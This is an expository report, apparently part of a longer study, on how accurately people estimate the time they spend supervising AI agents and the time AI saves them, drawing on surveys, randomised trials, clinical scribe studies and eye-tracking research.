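| Observed | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Survey 1 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Survey 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

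Survey 1 correlates perfectly with the observations and would be fine for finding out who reviews most, but a company that used it to plan staffing would hire two and a half times as many people as it needs. Survey 2 would be fine for staffing because its average is exactly right, but it wrongly ranks Ana, who reviews least, as the person who reviews most.

*Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* (DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of American clinicians that is similar to Survey 1. The clinicians reported how long they spent in the record system after clinic hours. Their answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the logged times but were two to three times as high. Other studies find far lower correlations, so nobody should count on one this high.

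The clinicians may not have been exaggerating much, either. In the logs, "after hours" did not begin until an hour after the last appointment ended. A doctor who stayed 50 minutes late to finish notes on each of four days could fairly report more than three hours of extra work, none of which would appear in the log. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* found that physicians reported an average of over five hours more after-hours time than the logs showed. It suggests, among other reasons, that they may have counted email and other digital chores.

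Whether a self-report looks accurate can depend on which log it is compared with. Collopy's *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* (1996) compared the answers of 401 managers and professionals with records of their computer use. On average, participants reported 3.9 hours of use a day. The computers logged 2.7 hours of active use and 4.0 hours of connection, so the reports were much too high as estimates of active use but almost exactly right for connection time. If a supervisor reports three hours a day with an agent, it makes sense to find out whether they mean three hours of attention or three hours with the window open before calling the answer inaccurate.

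Even when compared with connection time, the typical person's estimate was off by 47%. Collopy also found that light users overestimated their use and heavy users underestimated it, which makes people look more alike than they are. Suppose that one developer spends 60 minutes a day on oversight and reports 80, and another spends 240 and reports 200. The second spends four times as long as the first but reports spending only 2.5 times as long. A company that used these reports to find out whether running more agents takes more of people's time would underestimate the effect.

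### METR's survey of technical workers

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Respondents were asked separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

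METR asked about value in several ways because people differed in which version they found easiest to understand. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked what fraction of last month's value they would have produced in one month without AI. METR designed this question to match the one about months, so someone who would have needed two months should answer one half.

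The answers to the different questions didn't match, which surprised METR, and it calls the discrepancy meaningful. A multiplier of 1.4 means that about 29% of the value would have been missing without AI, while a multiplier of 2 means that half would have been, so the range is wide enough to matter. METR had also expected the question about copies to give higher answers, since splitting work among several people has costs, but that didn't clearly happen. The answers to the different questions correlated moderately, so people weren't answering at random. They seem to have had a rough sense that AI helps a lot and turned it into a number in whichever way the question suggested.

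That number may be too high. Seven people gave a multiplier of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew that developers in METR's randomised trial had thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't. If so, people's answers depend partly on what they already know about errors in self-reports.

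Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, but staff and their contacts were much more willing to respond. The invented figures below show how much this could distort a result.

| | Emailed | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 1% | 9 |

The overall response rate is 1.9%, and enthusiasts make up 10% of the people emailed but more than half of those who reply. Sending more emails wouldn't correct this, because the same kinds of people would reply. METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people without strong views.

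The most common fault in METR's data was that people's shares of working time added up to far more than 100%. METR flagged anyone whose answers came to at least 150% even on the lowest reading. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have been trying to describe real overlap, such as an agent running during a meeting. A form can prevent most of this by showing a running total and asking about simultaneous work separately. METR removed ten of its 359 original respondents for many signs of bad data. The choice of cutoff didn't affect most of its main results, though it could change the median for speed.

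Wu and colleagues had a much bigger problem with careless answers. They kept only 203 of the 583 responses to their survey of developers. They dropped 251 of the rest because people had finished a 20-to-30-minute questionnaire in under 13 minutes, or under 12 on the platform where they recruited paid participants. All 251 came from social media posts and referrals. A company that surveys its own staff will probably get fewer careless answers, but it's still worth recording how long people take to respond.

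METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, because their answers might be more grounded. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't work for measuring time, since a manager knows even less than the developer about how long the developer spent reading.

### What surveys show about reviewing

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional software engineers whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using AI. They surveyed them in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only task with an average answer above "about the same", and it was only slightly above, at 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

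Among people who answered both times, the average for reviewing rose from 2.93 to 3.16. This change could be due to chance, as could the changes in each of the other tasks. But when Vella and Blincoe grouped the tasks, they found a significant shift from designing, writing and refactoring towards reviewing, testing and debugging. This is some evidence that checking takes up a growing part of the job, though the data were collected before most developers used agents that work alone for long periods.

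These answers can't be converted into minutes. An engineer who has gone from 20 hours of writing a week to 18 can answer "less", and so can one who has gone from 20 to 10. The question also doesn't specify whether "less time" means per change or per week. Someone who used to review ten changes a week at 30 minutes each and now reviews 20 at 20 minutes each could honestly answer "less", because each change takes less time, or "more", because their weekly total has risen from five hours to six hours and 40 minutes.

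The list of tasks had no entry for instructing an AI system, either. Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of the time saved goes into "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. This is plausible and fits the engineers' written comments, but nobody asked them how much time this work took.

Rankings give a better idea of what reviewers concentrate on. In October 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 239 people who review code. They ranked eight activities by how much time each took, once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. These are the average ranks for five of the activities, where 1 means the most time:

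| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code or trying it out | 5.98 | 4.91 |

With AI-written changes, reviewers seem to consider it less important to read explanations and more important to find out whether the code works. This may be because they don't trust the explanations, as 65% of them reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes.

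A lower rank doesn't mean less time. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes reading the description of a human-written change and 5 minutes running the code, then spends 12 and 20 minutes on the same activities for an AI-written change. Reading the description now ranks below running the code, although it takes two minutes longer than before. The ranks always add up to 36, so if one activity moves up, another has to move down. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the ranks only as relative priorities. The survey can't show whether reviewing AI-written code takes longer overall.

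Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) suggests that the amount of editing wouldn't work as a stand-in for review time. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026, using a panel recruited from random addresses, so its sample is much more representative than METR's. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and reworked or mostly redid only 5%. Yet about one in six tasks took longer than before, and Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they reported saving time.

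One possible reason is that people can read closely and change very little. Another is that people may have used the time they saved to do more of the task or to do it better, which would have made the task take longer for reasons unrelated to checking. Epoch AI didn't ask about reading time separately, so its survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Effort is also different from time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, most often understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. These answers are compatible because forty minutes of reading unfamiliar code can be more tiring than two hours of writing your own. A survey about workload may therefore measure tiredness, hours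 or a mixture of the two.

### A model questionnaire

At the end of a working day, the supervisor answers the first five questions below and the supervisor's manager answers the last.

1. "Think of the last task you finished with an AI agent, even if you started it before today. When did you begin writing the instructions, and when did you finish with the result? Please look up the times if you can." Two clock times give the elapsed time without anyone having to estimate it. Asking for the last task stops people from choosing the one they remember best, which may have been a triumph or a disaster.

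2. "How many minutes did you personally spend on each of these: writing instructions, reading or testing the output, approving actions, correcting mistakes? Leave out time when only the agent was working." This asks for minutes, so the answers can go into a total. The word "personally" and the last sentence are there so that the export button comes out at about 20 minutes and not 54.

3. "While the agent was working, were you mostly watching it, doing other work and looking at it now and then, doing other work without looking, or taking a break?" Few people could say how many minutes of glances they made, so there is no point in asking. The answers don't yield minutes, but they show whose total is likely to be missing some background monitoring.

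4. "How many hours did you work today? How many were mainly for work with AI agents, including preparing instructions for later, and how many were mainly for other things?" People know their total hours fairly well, so this gives the rest of the answer something to fit into. The form should show whether the parts add up. "Mainly" keeps people from counting the same hour under both headings.

5. "Would you have done the task in question 1 without AI? If so, how many minutes of your own time do you think it would have taken?" People who would never have done the task can say so and don't have to invent a figure. "Do you think" is a reminder to whoever uses the data that the answer is a guess, which should stay separate from the recorded minutes.

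6. For the manager: "How much would it have mattered if nobody had done this task this month?" The answers could range from "not at all" to "a great deal". A manager can judge this without knowing anything about the time involved, and a rough scale is good enough to identify tasks that were fast but pointless.

If the developer in the example remembered everything perfectly, they would enter 10:00 and 10:54 for question 1, then 4, 9, 1 and 5 minutes for question 2, a total of 19 minutes of hands-on time. Their answer to question 3 would show that some glances are missing. But a developer with an ordinary memory might enter 15 minutes for reading instead of 9. The questionnaire would not reveal that mistake, since the clock times can only expose a total above 54 minutes.

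A survey that asks about the last task of the day collects one answer from each person, whether they finished one task or ten. To estimate the average time per task, the analyst should therefore weight each answer by the number of tasks the agent's log shows for that person. Without this weighting, the average would describe a typical person's last task of the day, which might be a small one done just before going home.

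It's worth trying the questions on a few people first and having them think aloud as they answer. Wu and colleagues did this with three participants, who struggled with a scale of five named levels of autonomy, so the researchers replaced it with a rating from 1 to 5. Many of METR's respondents complained that its survey was tiring. Asking these few questions on several randomly chosen days is probably better than sending everyone one long survey, and it reduces the effect of a single unusual day on the results.

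## Why people misjudge the time AI saves them

Researchers can use a randomised trial to check a group's estimates of the time AI saves, even though nobody can check one developer's guess at how long a particular task would have taken without it. If a coin flip decides which tasks people do with AI, those tasks should be about as hard as the ones done without it. Researchers can then compare the actual difference in time with people's estimates of it.

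### METR's first trial

The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the METR trial that also produced the labelled screen recordings. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use it as much or as little as they found helpful. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times.

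These are the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | −20% |
| Measured | 119 | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured change in time taken runs from +2% to +39%. The slowdown may have been very small, but a saving of 20% is far outside the interval. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning researchers, whose predictions were even less accurate. The economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the researchers predicted 38%.

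Self-reports can still be useful, since the measured times were self-reports too. The developers wrote down how long they had spent on each task, and METR compared these times with the screen recordings. For the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the reported times and 25% according to the length of the recordings. This shows that misreported times are a poor explanation for the slowdown, though it doesn't prove that each reported time was accurate, since adding 10% to every task would not change the slowdown.

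Other ways of handling the data also gave slowdowns. The time spent on changes after a colleague's review was missing for about one task in eight, and METR filled the gaps with averages. Using extreme values instead, first in one direction and then in the other, gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and got 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks are averaged. The slowdown was 34% without a correction for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance.

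The developers' mistake was therefore in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. Suppose a developer records 119 minutes for a task done with AI, which is about right, and believes that AI saved 20%. That implies the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand (119 / 0.8), roughly 50% more than the true figure of around 100.

The developers misjudged how AI would change the time their tasks took, but they could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

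The developers also had little chance of noticing a 20% difference from their own records. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, so one long task could easily hide a difference of that size between the two halves.

Nor could they know which tasks AI had helped with. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks, and the data can't narrow this down because nobody did the same task both ways. Here is a simplified example:

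| | Shorter half of tasks | Longer half of tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
| With AI | 70 minutes | 130 minutes | 100 minutes |

A developer who says that AI often saved time could be right even if it added time overall. For example, if half the tasks take 120 minutes without AI and half take 60, AI could cut the longer tasks to 70 minutes and stretch the shorter ones to 130. It would then save time on half the tasks, but the total would be the same as if it had added ten minutes to every task.

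### The follow-up

The slowdown no longer applies, because developers now use much more capable tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. AI changed task time by −18% (from −38% to +9%) for the returning developers and by −4% (from −15% to +9%) for the new ones, where negative means faster.

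Both intervals include zero, so from these numbers alone, AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

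Holding back one such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI.

| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 38 hours | 18.2 hours | 52% |
| Without the 20-hour task | 18 hours | 16.2 hours | 10% |

The 52% figure is right only if the developer would have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. Otherwise, the 10% figure is closer to AI's effect on the work the developer would have done anyway.

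Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Some developers had trouble timing their work with agents, which could also change the result. If the export button takes 45 minutes by hand, work with AI looks 56% faster if the developer records 20 minutes and 20% slower if they record 54. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it affects the people who run the most agents, and their results may matter most.

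METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The second trial also can't show whether people still misjudge the time they save. Some developers reported very high speedups, but they may have been as wrong as the developers in the first trial, or thinking of the tasks they had kept out of the second trial.

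*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a trial in which AI cut the time for three design tasks by about 20%. The saving was 32% on one task but only 4.5% on another, where it could have been due to chance. Someone who had tried AI only on the first task would expect too much from it on the other.

### Forecasts about simple tasks

More recent experiments have compared expected and actual savings directly, though on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 tasks that people could do in under five minutes, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Another group did the tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with the chatbot or alone.

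| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The actual saving was small enough that it could have been due to chance. AI made people about ten seconds slower on the easier versions of the tasks.

People predicted their unaided times well and their AI-assisted times badly. In METR's trial, the estimates developers made afterwards were wrong about the unaided time instead, because they had already recorded their time with AI and had to imagine working without it. In both cases, people overestimated how much AI helped when they guessed the time they didn't know. It may help to ask for the unaided estimate before a task begins and then log how long the task takes with AI. But the accurate forecasts were for tasks of a minute or two, and people may be much worse at forecasting a two-day job.

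A closely related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern among 1,237 people. Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting how much time it would save. The two papers share most of their authors and much of their design, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Brief practice with AI didn't help either. In a further experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people first did two tasks either alone or with AI, then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had just used AI believed more strongly that it would be faster, and chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. That was after a single session, but METR's developers had months to learn, and their estimate of the saving fell only from 24% to 20%.

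These results provide little evidence about agents that work alone for an hour, because typing the request for a 90-second task can take longer than doing the task, which is rarely true of a day's programming. But they show that a large gap between expected and actual time savings isn't limited to 16 developers or to complicated software.

### A trial in which people guessed too low

People don't always overestimate the time AI saves them. In an early trial of Copilot, freelance programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with the tool took 56% less time. Lobentanzer (2026) points out in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that they estimated their own gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured saving was wide, from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been closer to the truth than the averages suggest, but there is no sign that they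 exaggerated.

Lobentanzer explains the contrast with METR's trial by the kind of task. A web server is self-contained and easy to specify, whereas METR's developers worked in old, complicated projects that they knew better than the AI did. That could explain why AI helped in one trial and not in the other, but it doesn't quite explain people's guesses about the time saved. People may tend to say that AI saves them something like 20% to 35% regardless of the actual saving, so they overestimate when it saves nothing and underestimate when it saves a lot. Two trials aren't enough to establish this, but if it is true, an organisation can't correct its staff's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

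Lobentanzer's review concludes that expectations of AI are consistently too high, but some of its evidence is about sellers rather than the people doing the work. For example, Microsoft advertised that its note-taking tool DAX saved five minutes per patient visit, while one study found that it saved about 46 seconds per patient. The gap is a good reason to distrust the advertisement, but it doesn't show what the doctors believed.

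### AI note-taking in clinics

AI scribes listen to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. They are useful for comparing perceived and actual time savings because electronic health record systems already log how long clinicians spend on notes.

At the University of California, San Francisco, 252 physicians answered a survey about 90 days after they started using an AI scribe. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) reports that 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their time on documentation. Average logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments, so as a group the physicians were right about the direction of the change.

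But the physicians' answers were a poor guide to who had saved time. According to the paper's model, a physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, and even one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour had only a 43% chance. The overall relationship between logged and reported savings was weak enough to be due to chance.

The physicians may not be entirely to blame for this. They chose between answers such as "somewhat decreases time" and "significantly decreases time", which two people can easily interpret differently. The logged times came from Epic, which measures reading time poorly, so a physician's impression could sometimes be more accurate than the log. Even so, a manager couldn't use this survey to decide who should see more patients.

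People who compare their time before and after getting an AI scribe also credit it with any improvement that would have happened anyway. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, avoided this by randomly assigning 238 physicians to one of two scribes or none. Logged time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. The 1.7% difference with DAX could have been due to chance. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent 41 seconds less per note than before, while the control group spent 18 seconds less. A Nabla user who compared the two periods accurately would still have credited the tool with almost twice its real effect of about 23 seconds.

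*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a similar trend among 3,442 physicians. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for physicians with a digital scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for those without one, so the scribe accounted for about 12 seconds of the 30-second drop.

Larger savings do occur. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a randomised trial in which an AI scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of documentation per day. Another study, of five American institutions, compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with a much larger group who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that it found a reduction of 16 minutes in documentation per eight scheduled hours. Clinicians who say a scribe saves them a little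 time every day are therefore probably right on average.

People may be less reliable at estimating how much they work after hours. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who tried a scribe for three months. Before the trial, 25 reported spending at least eight hours a week in the record system outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. In the logs of the 45 heaviest users, after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, which could be due to chance. In the American study of five institutions, after-hours record time did not differ significantly between the groups either, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

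The Hawaiian comparison isn't entirely fair, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge, because the survey covers everyone and the logs cover only the heaviest users. The definitions of after-hours work also differ, since the log counted weekday work only before 7:00 or after 17:30. Time spent finishing notes between the last patient and 17:30 would still have appeared in the total time spent on notes, but that total fell by only 13.6 minutes a day. The clinicians probably saved some time, but much less than their answers suggest.

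In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians' comments about saving time agreed with the logs. One clinician estimated the saving at 15 minutes a day, close to the figure from the five institutions. Another found the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated", so people can notice when a tool disappoints them. However, agreeing with the logs on the direction of the change is fairly easy, and the physicians in San Francisco did so too.

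*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used observers, which helps because logs can miss time spent reading. Five trained observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. Documentation took 5.3 minutes without the scribe and 4.5 with it, a saving of 15%. The figure is rough because there were only nine clinicians, but it is in the same range as the savings in the logs. It therefore seems unlikely that clinicians save hours that the logs fail to show.

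### AI-drafted replies to patients

The evidence is less favourable for tools that draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* examined their use by 122 physicians. The physicians spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

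*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, found that clinicians used the AI draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of the draft finished writing sooner, but they spent longer reading before they began, and the total time in the inbox was about the same.

Suppose a doctor used to spend 30 seconds reading a message and 60 seconds answering it, and now spends 50 seconds reading the message and an AI-drafted reply, then 40 seconds editing the reply. The total is still 90 seconds, but the doctor may well feel faster, because they spend a third less time writing and the extra reading is easy to overlook.

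Neither study shows that these clinicians thought they were saving time. They may simply have liked the drafts, which could be a good enough reason to use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across trials in real clinics, while many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. This is stronger evidence that clinicians misjudged the time, but it isn't proof, because "burden" could mean effort rather than minutes.

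### Which explanations hold up

**Less effort feels like less time.** AI often makes work easier without making it shorter. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians using DAX reported a task load about 40 points lower than the control group on a scale of 0 to 400, although their logs showed no clear time saving. Physicians using Nabla did save time, but the reduction in their task load was slightly smaller, at about 32 points. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion*, AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale while average times stayed about the same. Some developers in METR's trial said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of all the developers kept using the code editor Cursor afterwards.

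This is good evidence that effort and time don't always change together, but it doesn't show that people mistake one for the other. A direct test would check whether the people who feel the most relief also overestimate their savings the most. Yu and colleagues found something close to this when people who dislike thinking hard predicted larger savings from AI, but those people hadn't done the tasks.

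Other findings suggest that people can separate how work feels from how long it takes. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants expected unaided work to be harder than it was, but correctly predicted how long it would take. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of software engineers about Copilot, found a correlation of only 0.34 between satisfaction with the tool and the time people said it saved them. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of just 30 minutes a week. If people based their time estimates only on how they felt about the tool, the correlation should be higher.

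**People leave out waiting and review.** The best evidence comes from the chatbot experiments. Participants using AI spent about 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the answer, but the average prediction for the entire task was 43 seconds. In a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it because the chatbot gave long answers that were hard to follow.

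The researchers didn't ask people to predict prompting and reading time separately, so it isn't certain which one people forgot, and they may have underestimated both. The evidence is also about forecasts, and someone who has just spent ten minutes reading an agent's output is less likely to forget that time than someone who is only imagining the task.

Forgetting the time spent on waiting and review can't by itself explain METR's result. In the labelled recordings, waiting took up about 4% of the time when AI was allowed, and review about 9%. Together, that is about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who forgot all 15 would remember 104 minutes, which is still longer than the 100 the task would have taken without AI and well above the 80 that the developers' estimates imply. Time spent writing prompts or drifting off to do something else could account for some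 of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

Developers also notice that AI output needs checking. Among the engineers Vella and Blincoe surveyed, 69% thought they spent less time overall on six development tasks, but one complained that AI had increased the time spent asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. Developers who are aware of this extra review and still report saving time may have underestimated how long the review takes, or they may really have saved more time elsewhere.

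**People remember the successes.** One developer in METR's study said that a task with an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI. Another wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand. If AI saves three hours on one task but adds 30 minutes to each of eight others, it adds an hour overall. But the three-hour saving is more memorable, and the small losses are hard to notice because nobody knows how long those eight tasks would have taken without AI.

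This is plausible, and Lijo's range of 3% to 82% is wide enough to include such successes. But the evidence is anecdotal, and the developer who wasted an hour remembered that too. An inexpensive test would be to ask people for an estimate after every task and another at the end of the month. If the monthly estimate were much higher than the average of the estimates made after each task, selective memory would be the likely reason.

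**People count extra work as time saved.** METR made its developers describe their tasks before the coin flip, so new tasks couldn't enter the measured times, but existing tasks could still grow. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take without it, though this could be due to chance. Some said they had added things they would otherwise have skipped. If a task grew from 100 minutes of work without AI to 149, a developer who finished it in 119 minutes with AI would be right to say that AI had saved 20% of the time the larger task would have taken.

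METR checked this by asking the developers whether AI had made their tasks grow. Those who said yes had a smaller slowdown than those who said no. If growing tasks had caused the slowdown, one would expect the opposite. The check isn't conclusive, because the groups were small and were based on the developers' own impressions, but it makes task growth a weak explanation for the slowdown in that trial.

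Extra work better explains the misjudgment in ordinary use, where nobody fixes the tasks in advance. A large part of the coding work in METR's transcript analysis would never have happened without AI, and respondents to its May 2026 survey may have counted such work as time saved. AI can also expand the work people already did. In Hawaii, notes grew 7% longer with the scribe. A clinician who estimates how long the same note would have taken without the scribe will report a bigger saving than the one calculated from logs, where the baseline is the time spent on earlier, shorter notes.

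**People repeat what they already believed.** This may be the simplest explanation. METR's developers expected a saving of 24% and reported 20%, and the economists and machine learning researchers expected even more, though they hadn't used AI in the trial. People who can't observe how long their work would have taken without AI would naturally fall back on their earlier opinion. This also fits the Copilot trial, since programmers who expected a moderate gain could have reported one even when the true gain was larger. However, it doesn't explain where the opinion came from, and any of the other four explanations could account for that.

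For short tasks, the explanation with the most direct evidence so far is that people forget the time they spend prompting the AI and reading its output. Clinicians probably like tools that save them little time because the tools reduce their effort. For long programming tasks, no explanation has been tested well enough to justify correcting people's estimates. An organisation that wants to know how much time AI saves will have to measure how long the work takes without it, not just adjust its staff's estimates.

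### Time saved by not checking

People can misjudge savings even when they time the work with a stopwatch. Lijo describes two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second appears to have saved 84 minutes and the first only 56, but the second gained the extra 28 minutes by skipping the oversight.

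Lijo cites an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond what the AI model could do well. Consultants with AI finished sooner than those without it, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

People may misjudge the time AI saves them partly because they trust it too much. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI model reviewed briefs that another AI had drafted, each containing nine figures. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate ten times too low, the review was quicker, but only because the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a mistake. People may respond differently, since the reviewer was a single AI model that had been told exactly what checking and mistakes would cost.

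Whether skipped checking is worth it depends on the price of a mistake. Lijo suggests reporting the cost at which the tool stops paying for itself:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03), or ten hours, to deal with later. For the second analyst, suppose that one draft in ten contains a mistake that the 28-minute check would have caught. Skipping the check then saves time only if such a mistake takes less than 280 minutes to deal with. A wrong colour on a slide would take far less, but a wrong figure that reaches a company's board could easily take more.

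## Measuring monitoring that leaves no record

The analyst who spent 28 extra minutes checking a draft corrected two figures, but a supervisor who watches an agent for 28 minutes, sees that it is doing everything right and leaves it alone has nothing to show for the time. This could be the most careful oversight anyone did that week, yet the log has no entry, an observer sees a person sitting still, and the supervisor may have forgotten about it by Friday.

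People can do at least three different things without leaving a record:

- Watching means looking at the agent's window or output without touching anything.
- Thinking about the work away from the screen also counts. While making coffee, for example, the developer might realise that the export button has to cope with accented names.
- Staying ready means doing something else, or nothing, while being able to respond quickly if the agent needs an answer.

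Oversight time includes watching and thinking but not staying ready, because someone who is only staying ready isn't instructing or checking anything. Standby time can still be expensive if an employer has to pay for it, so any report should list it separately.

Readiness is the easiest of the three to test, because the log shows when the agent asked for something and when it got an answer. The developer with the export button was at the desk the whole time but took three minutes to notice each request, and so wasn't very ready. Response times don't show what the person was doing between requests, though.

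The table shows what four other methods can detect.

| | Watching | Thinking away from the screen | Staying ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Detects it, but not whether the person is following | Misses it | Misses it |
| Prompts at random moments | Detect it | Detect it | People can report it, but not reliably |
| A second task | Detects it as lost performance | Detects it, but disrupts it | Mostly misses it |
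| Number of systems per person | Includes it in a total | Includes it in a total | Wrongly includes it if the person has spare time |

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker, often attached to the bottom of a screen, records where a person is looking many times a second. It can catch a two-second glance at an agent's window that no log would contain and few people would remember. Researchers mostly use it to measure fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than about 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Total fixation time shows how long someone spent on a piece of text. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

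*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to test whether people review code differently when they think AI wrote it. Each of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so the code itself couldn't explain a difference in reading time.

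Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially if it was complex. One six-line passage took about 15 seconds without the label and 20 with it. A more complex 25-line passage took about 15 seconds longer with the label, an increase of 60%. Very short passages showed no meaningful difference. The length of eye jumps barely changed in either case.

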